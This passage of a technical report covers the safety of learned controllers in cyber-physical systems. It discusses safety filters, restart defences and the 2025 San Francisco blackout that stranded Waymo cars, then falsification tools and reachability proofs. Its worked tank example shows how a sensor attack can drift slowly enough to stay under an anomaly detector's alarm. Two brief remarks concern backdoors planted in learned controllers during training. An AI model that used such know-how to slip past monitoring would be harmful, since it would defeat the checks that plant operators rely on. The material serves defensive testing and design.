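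The safety guarantee also requires the trusted controller and the decision module to run in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Some designs therefore put both on a separate chip. *S3A* (2012) adds a check on the computer itself, so the switch can respond to an intrusion before the plant's physical state looks wrong.

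### Filters that change dangerous commands

A safety filter keeps the learned controller running but checks each command before it reaches the actuators. If the command would break a limit, the filter replaces it, ideally with the closest safe one.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, April 2026) tested a filter on a simulated grid. The filter simulates the grid one step ahead and rejects a command if it predicts an overload. A line is overloaded when its loading, the power it carries divided by its limit, is above 1. Malik forced one line out of service and ran each controller 20 times, for at most 200 steps per run.

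| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Commands rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-layer controller with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

In the two-layer controller, a learned policy proposes general changes to the grid's layout, and a lower layer carries them out if they pass the safety check. All 20 runs lasted the full 200 steps, a success rate of 100 per cent. The success rate measures whether the grid stayed up after losing a line, not how soon the power flows returned to normal.

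The filter tripled the original policy's survival time, but peak line loading was still 14 per cent over the limit on average. This may be because the filter replaced rejected commands with no action, which can leave the other lines overloaded after one has failed. Malik's appendix describes this replacement, although the main text describes a search for the nearest safe command. The two-layer controller needed only one correction every four runs, so its success came mostly from proposing better commands.

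On a larger grid, the filter made little difference. All versions survived 200 steps, and the average peak loading was 0.88 for the plain policy and 0.87 for the complete design. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may miss overloads that build up slowly.

### When the fallback gets the same false data

The switch and the filter both depend on the state estimate. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone whose complex controller and safety controller receive the same sensor data. Malik's filter starts its simulation from the state the policy observes, and the tests included no false readings.

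If an attacker makes the tank's level sensor read 100 millimetres low, the decision module switches to the fallback at a reading of 900 millimetres, when the water has already reached the rim. The valve takes another four minutes to shut, so the tank overflows. A filter would approve the same commands because it would rely on the same false reading. In a stealthy attack, the anomaly detector raises no alarm either, so nothing else triggers the fallback.

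The engineers could allow for sensor error by lowering the switching level. Lowering it by 10 millimetres to cover ordinary noise would barely reduce the time the learned controller runs. But to cover a false offset of 100 millimetres, they would have to lower it to 800 millimetres, which is the target level, and the learned controller would hardly ever run.

A separate sensor is a better solution, as it was for emergency braking in Chen and colleagues' tests of OpenPilot. For the tank, a float switch wired directly to the valve would work, provided the attacker can't reach it.

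### Losing a sensor

If the system can tell which sensor is wrong, it can ignore that sensor and predict the state from a model. For the tank, the estimator would keep count of the water from the commands alone:

x̂(t+1) = x̂(t) + 20·u₁(t) − 10·u₂(t)

u₁ and u₂ are again the valve and pump commands. The count should start from an estimate saved before the attack, because false readings have distorted the later estimates. The system therefore has to store its estimates for longer than it usually takes to detect an attack.

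The prediction becomes less reliable with time. Suppose the starting estimate is off by up to 20 millimetres, and leaks and inaccurate flow rates can add up to 2 millimetres of error a minute. After k minutes the error is at most 20 + 2k millimetres. If the controller holds the predicted level at 800 millimetres, the true level could reach 900 millimetres after 40 minutes. By then the operators need a working sensor, or they have to shut the valve.

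An unstable plant allows much less time, because an error in the starting estimate grows at every step even with a perfect model. The attacker's offset grew in the same way when false readings followed the plant's own rule.

### Restarting from trusted software

Ignoring a sensor does not help if the intruder controls the software. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes restarting the computer on a timer, whether or not anything seems wrong. The computer loads a trusted copy of its software from read-only memory and keeps all outside connections off while a safety controller runs the plant. It sets a separate hardware timer for the next restart, then reconnects and returns control to the main controller.

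*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) reports that its version guarantees that an attacker cannot damage the plant. To achieve this, the restart has to come before the attacker can push the plant beyond recovery. Suppose an intruder takes over the tank's controller as soon as it reconnects and opens the valve. A restart takes two minutes, during which the valve stays open, and the valve then needs four minutes to shut. If T is the time between reconnecting and the next restart, the tank stays safe as long as

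20 × (T + 2 + 4) ≤ 1,000 − level

If the water starts at 800 millimetres, T can be at most four minutes. If the safety controller first lowers the water to 600, the maximum rises to 14 minutes. Frequent restarts are practical for a slow plant, but a drone may crash before its computer has finished restarting. Some designs use a second controller during the restart. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) proposes a method that needs only one ordinary processor, although it deals with software faults, not attacks.

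Restarting from a trusted copy removes altered software and restores a learned component's stored parameters if someone has changed them. It does not protect against false signals from outside, and the intruder may get back in through the same flaw. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the trusted copy contains it too.

Sometimes the system can keep working with reduced function. Bagchi and colleagues discuss cars that receive extra information from roadside sensors and other vehicles. They argue that each car still needs reliable perception of its own, so that it can drive with less information when the wireless link fails.

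### When stopping is not safe

Stopping is usually a good fallback for a single car, because other drivers can go round it and someone can fetch it, but much depends on where it stops. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that this term needs a minimum standard. He says a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation, which relies on a human as the fallback.

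A drone falls if its motors stop. It needs battery power, a reasonably accurate estimate of its position and clear ground below to land safely. A power grid can't pause because supply has to match demand continuously. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but shifts its power onto other lines, which may then overload too.

With a fleet, the difficulty is that many cars may stop for the same reason, at the same time and in the same streets.

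### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the utility's San Francisco customers, or 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car waits until a remote assistant confirms that it may go. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants answer questions from the software but do not drive the cars. The software can accept or reject their advice.

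Waymo (2026) gave its timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

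Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, gave a different account of the start, telling a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". According to The Voice of San Francisco, her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. A city supervisor said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets.

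Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars entered the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo says the total also includes ordinary traffic delays. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself.

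The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 other cases and that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

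### How a queue for help grows

Waymo's filing doesn't say how many requests arrived, so the numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose 60 assistants each need two minutes per request. Together they can answer 1,800 requests an hour. A blackout then raises the demand to 5,000 an hour. After t hours, the backlog is

requests waiting = (5,000 − 1,800) × t

After 15 minutes, 800 requests are waiting. The assistants handle 1,800 an hour, so the next car to request help will wait 800/1,800 of an hour, or about 27 minutes. If demand then falls to 600 an hour, the assistants need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

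The same team could handle a steady 1,700 requests an hour without a lasting backlog. A smaller outage might therefore show little about how badly a larger one would go, and Waymo says its confirmation system worked in smaller outages. Faster connections would not help much, because the typical one-way delay between a car and an assistant is only 150 to 250 milliseconds.

Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants answer requests can matter. If they help a blocked car before the one blocking it, the blocked car still can't move.

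Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That may be enough when cars run into unrelated problems at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need help with the same problem within minutes.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, it described better training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

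Reducing the number of requests addresses the cause of the queue. In the hypothetical case, Waymo would have to cut requests by 64 per cent or employ nearly three times as many assistants. But the confirmations were a precaution, and with fewer of them the cars must make more decisions correctly without human help. This change also depends on someone marking the correct area in time.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips. PG&E had also been too optimistic about when power would return.

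Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). This seems reasonable, because an earthquake could cut power, block roads and disable phone networks at the same time. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the new rules to address.

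The public record still has gaps. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the number three weeks later. At the hearing, it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity for remote help.

### The July 2026 gridlock

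On 4 July 2026, crowds in San Francisco's Presidio watched fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the congestion afterwards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. Koopman explained that a car without a connection can't get remote help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once even when connections work. Nobody has shown that lost connections caused these cars to stall. But the trouble did not start with dark traffic lights, so Waymo's main changes after the blackout would have done little to prevent it.

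A fleet therefore needs a fallback that works without a remote human, such as pulling into a side street while there is still room. The operator can also keep cars away from an event it knows about in advance, as Waymo later did for the November storm.

### Running a plant by hand

Companies that run industrial plants can fall back on their own staff, as Ukraine's power companies did in 2015, but few are confident they could work this way for long.

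The best-known figure on manual operation comes from the *State of ICS/OT Security Survey*, presented on 10 November by the training institute SANS (2026). The survey covers the control systems of plants, pipelines and power grids. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS surveyed 696 practitioners. They were asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Only 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said partially, and 40 per cent did not know.

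Even 48 hours may not be enough. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that 31 per cent of the ransomware incidents in the survey kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11 per cent for one to three months.

In a separate SANS survey, senior security executives were much more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if an attacker fully compromised the company's office computers, and 62 per cent expected to use manual controls for a time. The two groups answered different questions, so they may not disagree. An executive who expects to use manual controls "for a time" may be thinking of one day. SANS doesn't say how many executives took part, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

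These answers are all opinions about what a plant could do, and many respondents have little experience to base them on. Only 29 per cent test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent have never formally tested them. Executives reported that attack drills require office IT security staff in 83 per cent of cases, but plant managers and front-line operators in only 58 per cent. If the control network failed, these managers and operators would have to turn the valves, and they would need gauges that work without it.

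## Searching for failures in simulation and proving their absence

Causing failures in a working physical system is expensive and risky, but engineers can crash a simulated car thousands of times. A falsifier is a program that searches for inputs that make the simulated system violate a stated requirement. Reachability analysis instead aims to prove that no such input exists.

### Turning a requirement into a number

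A falsifier needs a requirement that a computer can check. Engineers usually write it in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. "Speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds" becomes

G[0,20] (speed ≤ 120)

The operator G means "at every moment in the window", F means "at some moment in the window", and U means that one condition holds until another becomes true.

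Checking the formula against a simulated run gives only a yes or a no. The robustness value also gives the margin. It is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it. The computer builds it up from simple comparisons:

| Statement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| Speed ≤ 120 at one moment | 120 minus the speed |
| Not A | The value of A with its sign reversed |
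| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| A at every moment in a window (G) | The smallest value of A in the window |
| A at some moment in a window (F) | The largest value of A in the window |

For the speed requirement, the result is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) applies this to a standard test problem, a simulated car with an automatic transmission that starts from rest. The falsifier chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. With full throttle at the first three points, no throttle afterwards and no braking, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the run passes by about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the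 speed reaches 120.2 and the run fails by about 0.2.

In the passing run, the car goes over 120 shortly after the 20-second mark, which the formula allows. If that speed is dangerous, the engineers have written the wrong requirement, and no falsifier will detect the mistake. The robustness value is only a margin in the units of the formula and does not measure how likely a failure is or how much harm it would do.

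### Searching for a negative value

Randomly chosen inputs rarely break the speed requirement. In the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for these tools, random search found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. If a failure needs the first four throttle settings to be in the top 5 per cent of their range, a random choice meets that condition about six times in a million, before counting any condition on the brakes.

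The robustness value guides the search. If one run peaks at 110 and another at 115, their values are 10 and 5, so the falsifier tries more inputs like the second. The "smaller of" and "larger of" rules can make the value's slope change abruptly, so most tools use organised trial and error instead of derivatives.

This works badly when the robustness value does not change. Some requirements for the same car concern the selected gear, which is always a whole number. The value then stays at a fixed level such as 0.5 over wide ranges of throttle and brake settings, so it doesn't show which settings are closer to a failure.

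Mixed units cause a similar problem. One requirement is that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions a minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays at or below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the computer takes the larger of two values. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 30. The values are 400 and 5, so the result is 400. A small change in the car's speed doesn't change this result, although the falsifier has to raise that speed to find a failure.

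Some tools run fewer simulations by learning a model of the system and searching that model instead. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, fit a neural network to earlier runs, turn it into explicit equations and calculate an input that should violate the requirement. They then test that input on the original system, because the learned model may be wrong. If the system meets the requirement, they add the run to the data and repeat. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer experiments than methods that don't model the dynamics.

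### What a learned component adds

A camera makes the search space far larger. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 levels. The number of possible images has more than 4.3 million digits, and nearly all of those images are meaningless noise.

A classifier's label can also flip abruptly from "car" to "no car", and the robustness value may then jump from well above zero to well below it, with no earlier decline to guide the search. Most misread images do no harm to the vehicle, as the tests with stop signs showed, so a tool that only collects adversarial inputs can produce thousands of errors without finding a crash.

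Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, deal with these problems by splitting the search in two. Their main example is an emergency braking system. Its radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on a camera and an image classifier to detect a car ahead. The requirement is that the vehicle never hits a stationary car. The method has four steps:

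1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the vehicle avoids a collision.
2. Replace it with one that is always wrong, and find the safe starts again.
3. Keep the starts that are safe in the first case but not in the second. Only there can the classifier's errors decide the outcome.
4. Look for pictures from those starts that the real classifier misreads, and run the complete simulation with them.

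The first two steps need no images, because the replacement classifiers don't use any. For the fourth step, Dreossi and colleagues described each picture by three numbers: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They spread 1,000 pictures evenly over the ranges of these numbers and ran them through AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. AlexNet often missed a car in the middle of the road, between the two lanes.

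They then simulated six starts with a misread picture:

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

At 25 mph, five extra metres made the same kind of error harmless. In the 27 mph case, the researchers also moved the other car to the side of the picture, where AlexNet recognised it. The value rose from −23.86 to 9.09, which is good evidence that the misreading caused the crash. (The value here is a distance in metres, so the simulated vehicle apparently drives on through the obstacle. A value of −24 is no worse a crash than −5.)

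A second classifier, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, but the error had no effect because the radar handles everything within 30 metres.

The method can find only failures that its three numbers can describe, so it would miss one caused by fog or an unusual lorry unless someone added a number for it. The always-wrong classifier may also not be the worst one. A controller that copes with a constant error could conceivably fail when the classifier detects the car, loses it and detects it again, and step 3 might then discard a dangerous start.

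### Finding the most probable failure

An ordinary falsifier may return a failure that needs an absurd series of coincidences. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, looks for the most probable failure instead. It treats the search as a game. At each step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a pedestrian's next move, and earns a score with three parts:

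- the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so that likelier choices lose fewer points
- a large bonus if the system fails
- a penalty if the run ends without a failure, which grows with the distance by which the system missed one

The program improves its choices over many runs, usually through reinforcement learning or a tree search.

Suppose a car crashes if the errors of its distance sensor over six steps add up to six standard deviations. With normally distributed noise, the logarithm of a sequence's probability is, apart from a constant,

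−½ × (e₁² + e₂² + … + e₆²)

A sequence with one error of 6 and five of zero has a log-likelihood of −18, leaving out a constant shared by all sequences of this length, while a sequence of six errors of 1 has −3. The second sequence is therefore e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as likely, so the engineers should deal with a run of small errors first.

The answer depends on the probabilities the engineers supply. If they assume that each error is independent of the last, the program will underestimate how likely a sensor is to drift. It also returns individual sequences rather than the overall probability of failure, which may come mostly from many less likely sequences.

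### Letting the search choose the sensor errors

An attacker doesn't draw errors at random, so their probability is no guide. To model an attack, engineers can drop the probabilities and let the falsifier choose the false part of each reading within a limit:

minimise the robustness value over s(0), s(1), …, subject to |s(t)| ≤ ε

Here s(t) is the amount added to the true reading at step t, and ε is the most the attacker can add. Further limits can specify which sensors the attacker can reach and for how long. The search uses the whole simulator, including the controller, so it models an attacker who knows the system well.

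The requirement can cover stealth too. In the 800-millimetre tank, the chi-squared detector raises an alarm when a residual exceeds 6 millimetres. The engineers could require that the water stays at or below 1,000 millimetres or the alarm goes off:

G (level ≤ 1,000) or F (|r| > 6)

The robustness value is the larger of two numbers: 1,000 minus the highest level, and the largest residual minus 6. If the attacker suddenly lowers the reading by 200 millimetres, the second number is 194, so the alarm goes off and the requirement holds. If the reading drifts by 5.9 millimetres a minute for 34 minutes, the two numbers are −0.6 and −0.1. The robustness value is then −0.1, so the falsifier has found a stealthy attack.

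The result depends on how well the limits match what a real attacker can do. If ε is too large, the falsifier will report attacks that nobody can carry out, and if it is too small, it will miss some feasible ones. A search that finds no attack does not prove that none exists.

### A language model as the falsifier

A person who knows cars would immediately violate the speed requirement by pressing the accelerator and staying off the brake, but a numerical search starts without that knowledge. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore used a language model to choose the inputs in work published in September 2026.

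The model receives the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the ten most recent attempts. Each attempt includes the robustness value, some output readings and the moment that determined the value, such as "speed 119.6 at 20 seconds". The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats until the robustness value is negative.

The main tests used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition, with ten attempts at each. The researchers ranked tools by how many attempts succeeded, then by the average number of simulations a success took. The language model came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with the best existing tool. It broke six of them on the first simulation in all ten attempts. The table gives the average number of simulations for some of the 21 requirements and, where fewer than ten attempts succeeded, the number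 that did.

| Requirement | Best competition tool | Language model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays at or below 120 for 20 s | 4.8 | 1.0 | No success |
| Combined requirement on a chain of cars (CCx) | 110.5 | 9.0 | 338.1 (7 of 10) |
| Neural-network controller (NNx) | 192.3 | 1.0 | No success |
| Neural-network controller (NN) | 2.0 | 97.0 (1 of 10) | 38.6 |
| Neural-network controller (NNβ) | 30.9 | No success | No success |
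| Steam condenser with a neural controller (SC) | 45.1 | No success | No success |

The language model did poorly on learned controllers. It broke one of the four requirements immediately, did worse than random guessing on another, and never broke the other two. It also never broke two of the gear requirements, where the robustness value is flat. Some of these attempts might have succeeded with more simulations, because the researchers stopped each one after 100 to save money, while the other tools had up to 1,500. But the best tool needed fewer than 50 simulations on average to break each of the two neural-controller requirements that the language model never broke.

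An ablation with a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, removed parts of the method to see which ones produced the advantage. With only numbered inputs and robustness values, the model needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed requirement and failed in one attempt out of ten. With the names and the formula added, it always succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average. For the requirement that combines engine speed and car speed, the average fell from 42.6 to 33.9 with the names and the formula, to 15.3 with output readings and to 9.7 with the decisive moment.

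More information did not always help. On one requirement for the chain of cars (CC5), the model succeeded in all ten attempts when given only numbers, but in only seven when given all the information.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list several limits. The method works best when signals have meaningful names, such as "throttle", and less well when the names reveal little about cause and effect. It is also slow, with each round on the car model taking gpt-5-mini 82 seconds on average. On one requirement, gpt-5-mini needed 4.8 simulations, compared with 5.9 for the best tool, so it took about six and a half minutes to save one simulation. That is worthwhile only if a simulation takes many minutes or costs a lot. The researchers studied the reasoning only in a different, open model because OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of its own models.

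The benchmarks are public, so the models may have been trained on them, and the tests can't rule this out. But gpt-5-mini is more than a year old and larger models mostly did better in the tests, so a current model would probably score higher. The competing tools may also have improved. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers a newer round of the competition.

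### Computing every state the system can reach

A falsifier tests one run at a time, while reachability analysis covers many starting states at once. It computes a set that contains every state the system can enter from any of them. If that set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe whichever of those states it starts in.

A one-line controller shows how this works and where it goes wrong:

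u = −ReLU(x)

x′ = x + 0.5u

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The state x starts between 0.8 and 1.2, and x′ is the next state.

The simplest method tracks each quantity as a separate interval. Since x lies in [0.8, 1.2], u lies in [−1.2, −0.8] and 0.5u in [−0.6, −0.4]. Adding the lowest ends and then the highest ends gives

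x′ in [0.8 − 0.6, 1.2 − 0.4] = [0.2, 0.8]

The true range is much narrower. For positive x, the controller gives u = −x, so x′ = 0.5x, which lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The interval method combined the smallest x with the strongest command, but the controller gives its strongest command only when x is largest.

Suppose the requirement is that x′ stays at or below 0.7. The system always meets it, but the computed set reaches 0.8, so the analysis can't confirm this and raises a false alarm. A falsifier, by contrast, reports only failures that happen in the simulator, but it may miss others.

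The excess grows because each step starts from the previous step's oversized set:

| Step | True range | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.15 | −0.55 to 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.05 to 0.075 | −0.9 to 0.7 |

By step 10 the computed set extends down to −3, while the real state is within 0.002 of zero.

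One remedy is to track how the command depends on the state. If the tool records that u = −x, the two terms partly cancel and it gets the exact answer. Tracking this dependence is harder when a neuron's input interval includes zero, where ReLU bends, because no single straight line describes ReLU over that interval. The tool has to enclose the bend between two lines, which adds some excess for every such neuron.

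Another remedy is to split the starting set. If the tool treats [0.8, 1.0] and [1.0, 1.2] separately, plain intervals give [0.3, 0.6] and [0.4, 0.7]. Neither exceeds 0.7, which is enough to prove the requirement. But the number of pieces multiplies with each state variable. Cutting each of six variables into eight parts gives 262,144.

### RampoNN: discarding the safe cases first

Reachability analysis can also speed up a falsifier by ruling out parts of the search space. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) does this for control programs written by hand. Such a program takes one of several branches each time it runs. Four branches and ten runs give 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, and a failure may depend on one of them.

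RampoNN first works out the smallest and largest command each branch can give. It then uses a neural-network model of the plant to bound the robustness value for every run that begins with a given sequence of branches. If the lowest possible value is above zero, it discards all those runs. If the bounds include zero, it looks at longer sequences. An ordinary falsifier then searches the remaining runs.

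This saves time only if there are few false alarms. Tsujio and colleagues built their networks with Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves that are easy to bound, instead of ReLU. For a water tank modelled with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the computed set was about 2.5 times as large as the range they found by sampling, compared with about 220 times as large with ReLU. The search with ReLU could discard almost nothing and reached the three-hour time limit.

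With the tighter bounds, RampoNN found more failures than the other methods tested, in up to 98.27 per cent less time. The researchers also used it to repair an engine controller that had to keep the car's speed below 100 or the engine below 4,300 revolutions a minute. RampoNN found a failure in the first version in 40 seconds. The researchers then added a branch for high speeds, and RampoNN took about a minute to find a new failure at the switch to that branch. It found no failures in the third version after searching for 17 minutes.

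This last result is not a proof, because the bounds rule out failures only in the discarded sequences, and the search of the remaining sequences can miss failures. The bounds also depend on a limit on the plant model's error, which Tsujio and colleagues assume is given and correct. The falsifier can represent an attack by adding false amounts to the sensor readings, but Tsujio and colleagues give no limit on the size of those amounts.

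### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP also has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 problems, all run on the same computer. The table shows how long three of the tools took for some of these proofs. "No proof" means the tool could not decide.

| Problem | Hidden layers | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
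|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance when the one ahead slows | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Four-rotor drone reaches and holds its height | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | No proof |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
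| Spacecraft stays within a speed limit while docking | 2 of 256 | 40 s | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

The two robot controllers have the same size and task, but the developers trained the second on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA's proof for it took less than a hundredth of the time. Designing a controller so that tools can check it may therefore help more than waiting for faster tools.

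No tool has solved the docking problem, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. CORA's computed set "explodes over time", as in the small example. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach found a proof after the range of starting speeds was halved. For the drone, JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six uncertain starting values was limited to a hundredth of its original range.

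The tools also showed that some controllers were unsafe. Three tools found a run in which a simple aeroplane model leaves its permitted region. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem with four starting climb rates, the tools proved safety for two rates and found violations for the other two, assuming that the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations.

None of the networks has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. Their largest input is 12 numbers, compared with 1.8 million for the camera image in the braking example. The tools can solve essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach has become faster and now completes one of its proofs in 14 minutes instead of 40.

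### What a proof assumes

A proof holds only for a particular set of starting states, a period of time and a written requirement. The result for the car that keeps its distance covers the first five seconds after the car starts at 30 to 30.2 metres a second, at least 79 metres behind the other car.

The equations for the plant have to be right, even in details that look minor. In one problem, a network has to bring a pendulum into a permitted range of angles and keep it there. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only handle a network that updates continuously, and under that assumption it found that the same network violates the requirement. No proof about a model can show how far the model differs from the real machine.

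The competition's problems also give each controller the true state of the plant, and none includes an attack on the sensor readings. A tool can model such an attack by letting each reading differ from the true value by up to a stated amount. In the ReLU example, if the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.1, the next state lies between 0.35 and 0.65, which is still within the limit of 0.7. The proof works only for shifts of up to 0.2.

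Such a limit suits an attacker who can only disturb a sensor slightly, but it is poorly suited to the stealthy attack on an unstable plant, where the false part of the reading starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 per cent at each step. A proof that allows for errors of up to 0.1 covers only the first 12 steps.

A proof protects only partly against attacks on the network itself. It covers every input in its set, so it would cover a backdoor triggered by an unusual combination of speeds and positions within that set. A trigger painted on the floor would fall outside the proof if the model used in it has no camera. The proof also doesn't apply to a network altered after the tool checked it, so the operator has to make sure that the machine runs the version the tool checked.

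## Testing on hardware, in red-team exercises and in service

Falsification and proof both work on a model of the system, so engineers also have to find out where the real machine differs from the model, preferably before the machine is in public use.

### What a simulator leaves out

The effect of delay is easy to calculate. In the earlier one-variable plant, a command of −0.7 times the reading halves a deviation that would otherwise grow by 20 per cent a step. If every reading arrives one step late, the plant follows

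x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t−1)

The state now swings back and forth, but the swings shrink by about 16 per cent a step. If the readings arrive two steps late, the swings grow by about 6 per cent a step and the controller drives the plant out of bounds. A simulator that delivers every reading instantly would not show either behaviour.

Real sensors also collect dirt and suffer from glare, and real networks drop messages. Bulusu adds that valves stick and that clocks drift apart, so a controller combines readings from different moments. A system can pass laboratory tests under normal conditions and then fail in the field when several of these problems coincide. Simulators rarely model the people involved either. Few engineers would have thought to simulate the city's long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout.

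Engineers usually approach reality in steps:

| Step | What is real | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | The controller and its software | The plant and usually the sensors |
| Physical testbed | Controllers, network, sensors and a small plant | Full size, years of wear, a working crew |
| Closed track | The whole vehicle | Ordinary traffic and most weather |
| Limited service | Everything, within set limits | Whatever lies outside those limits |

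In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the plant and sends the real controller the signals its sensors would produce. The controller's commands go back into the simulation. The simulation has to keep pace with real time so that a late command has the same effect as it would on the real plant. For the water tank, such a test would reveal an overloaded controller but not ice on the level gauge, unless the simulation included ice.

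Each step costs more than the one before and allows fewer dangerous tests. A failure found on the track is therefore worth reproducing in the simulator, where engineers can cheaply vary the speed, light and distance.

### Fault injection

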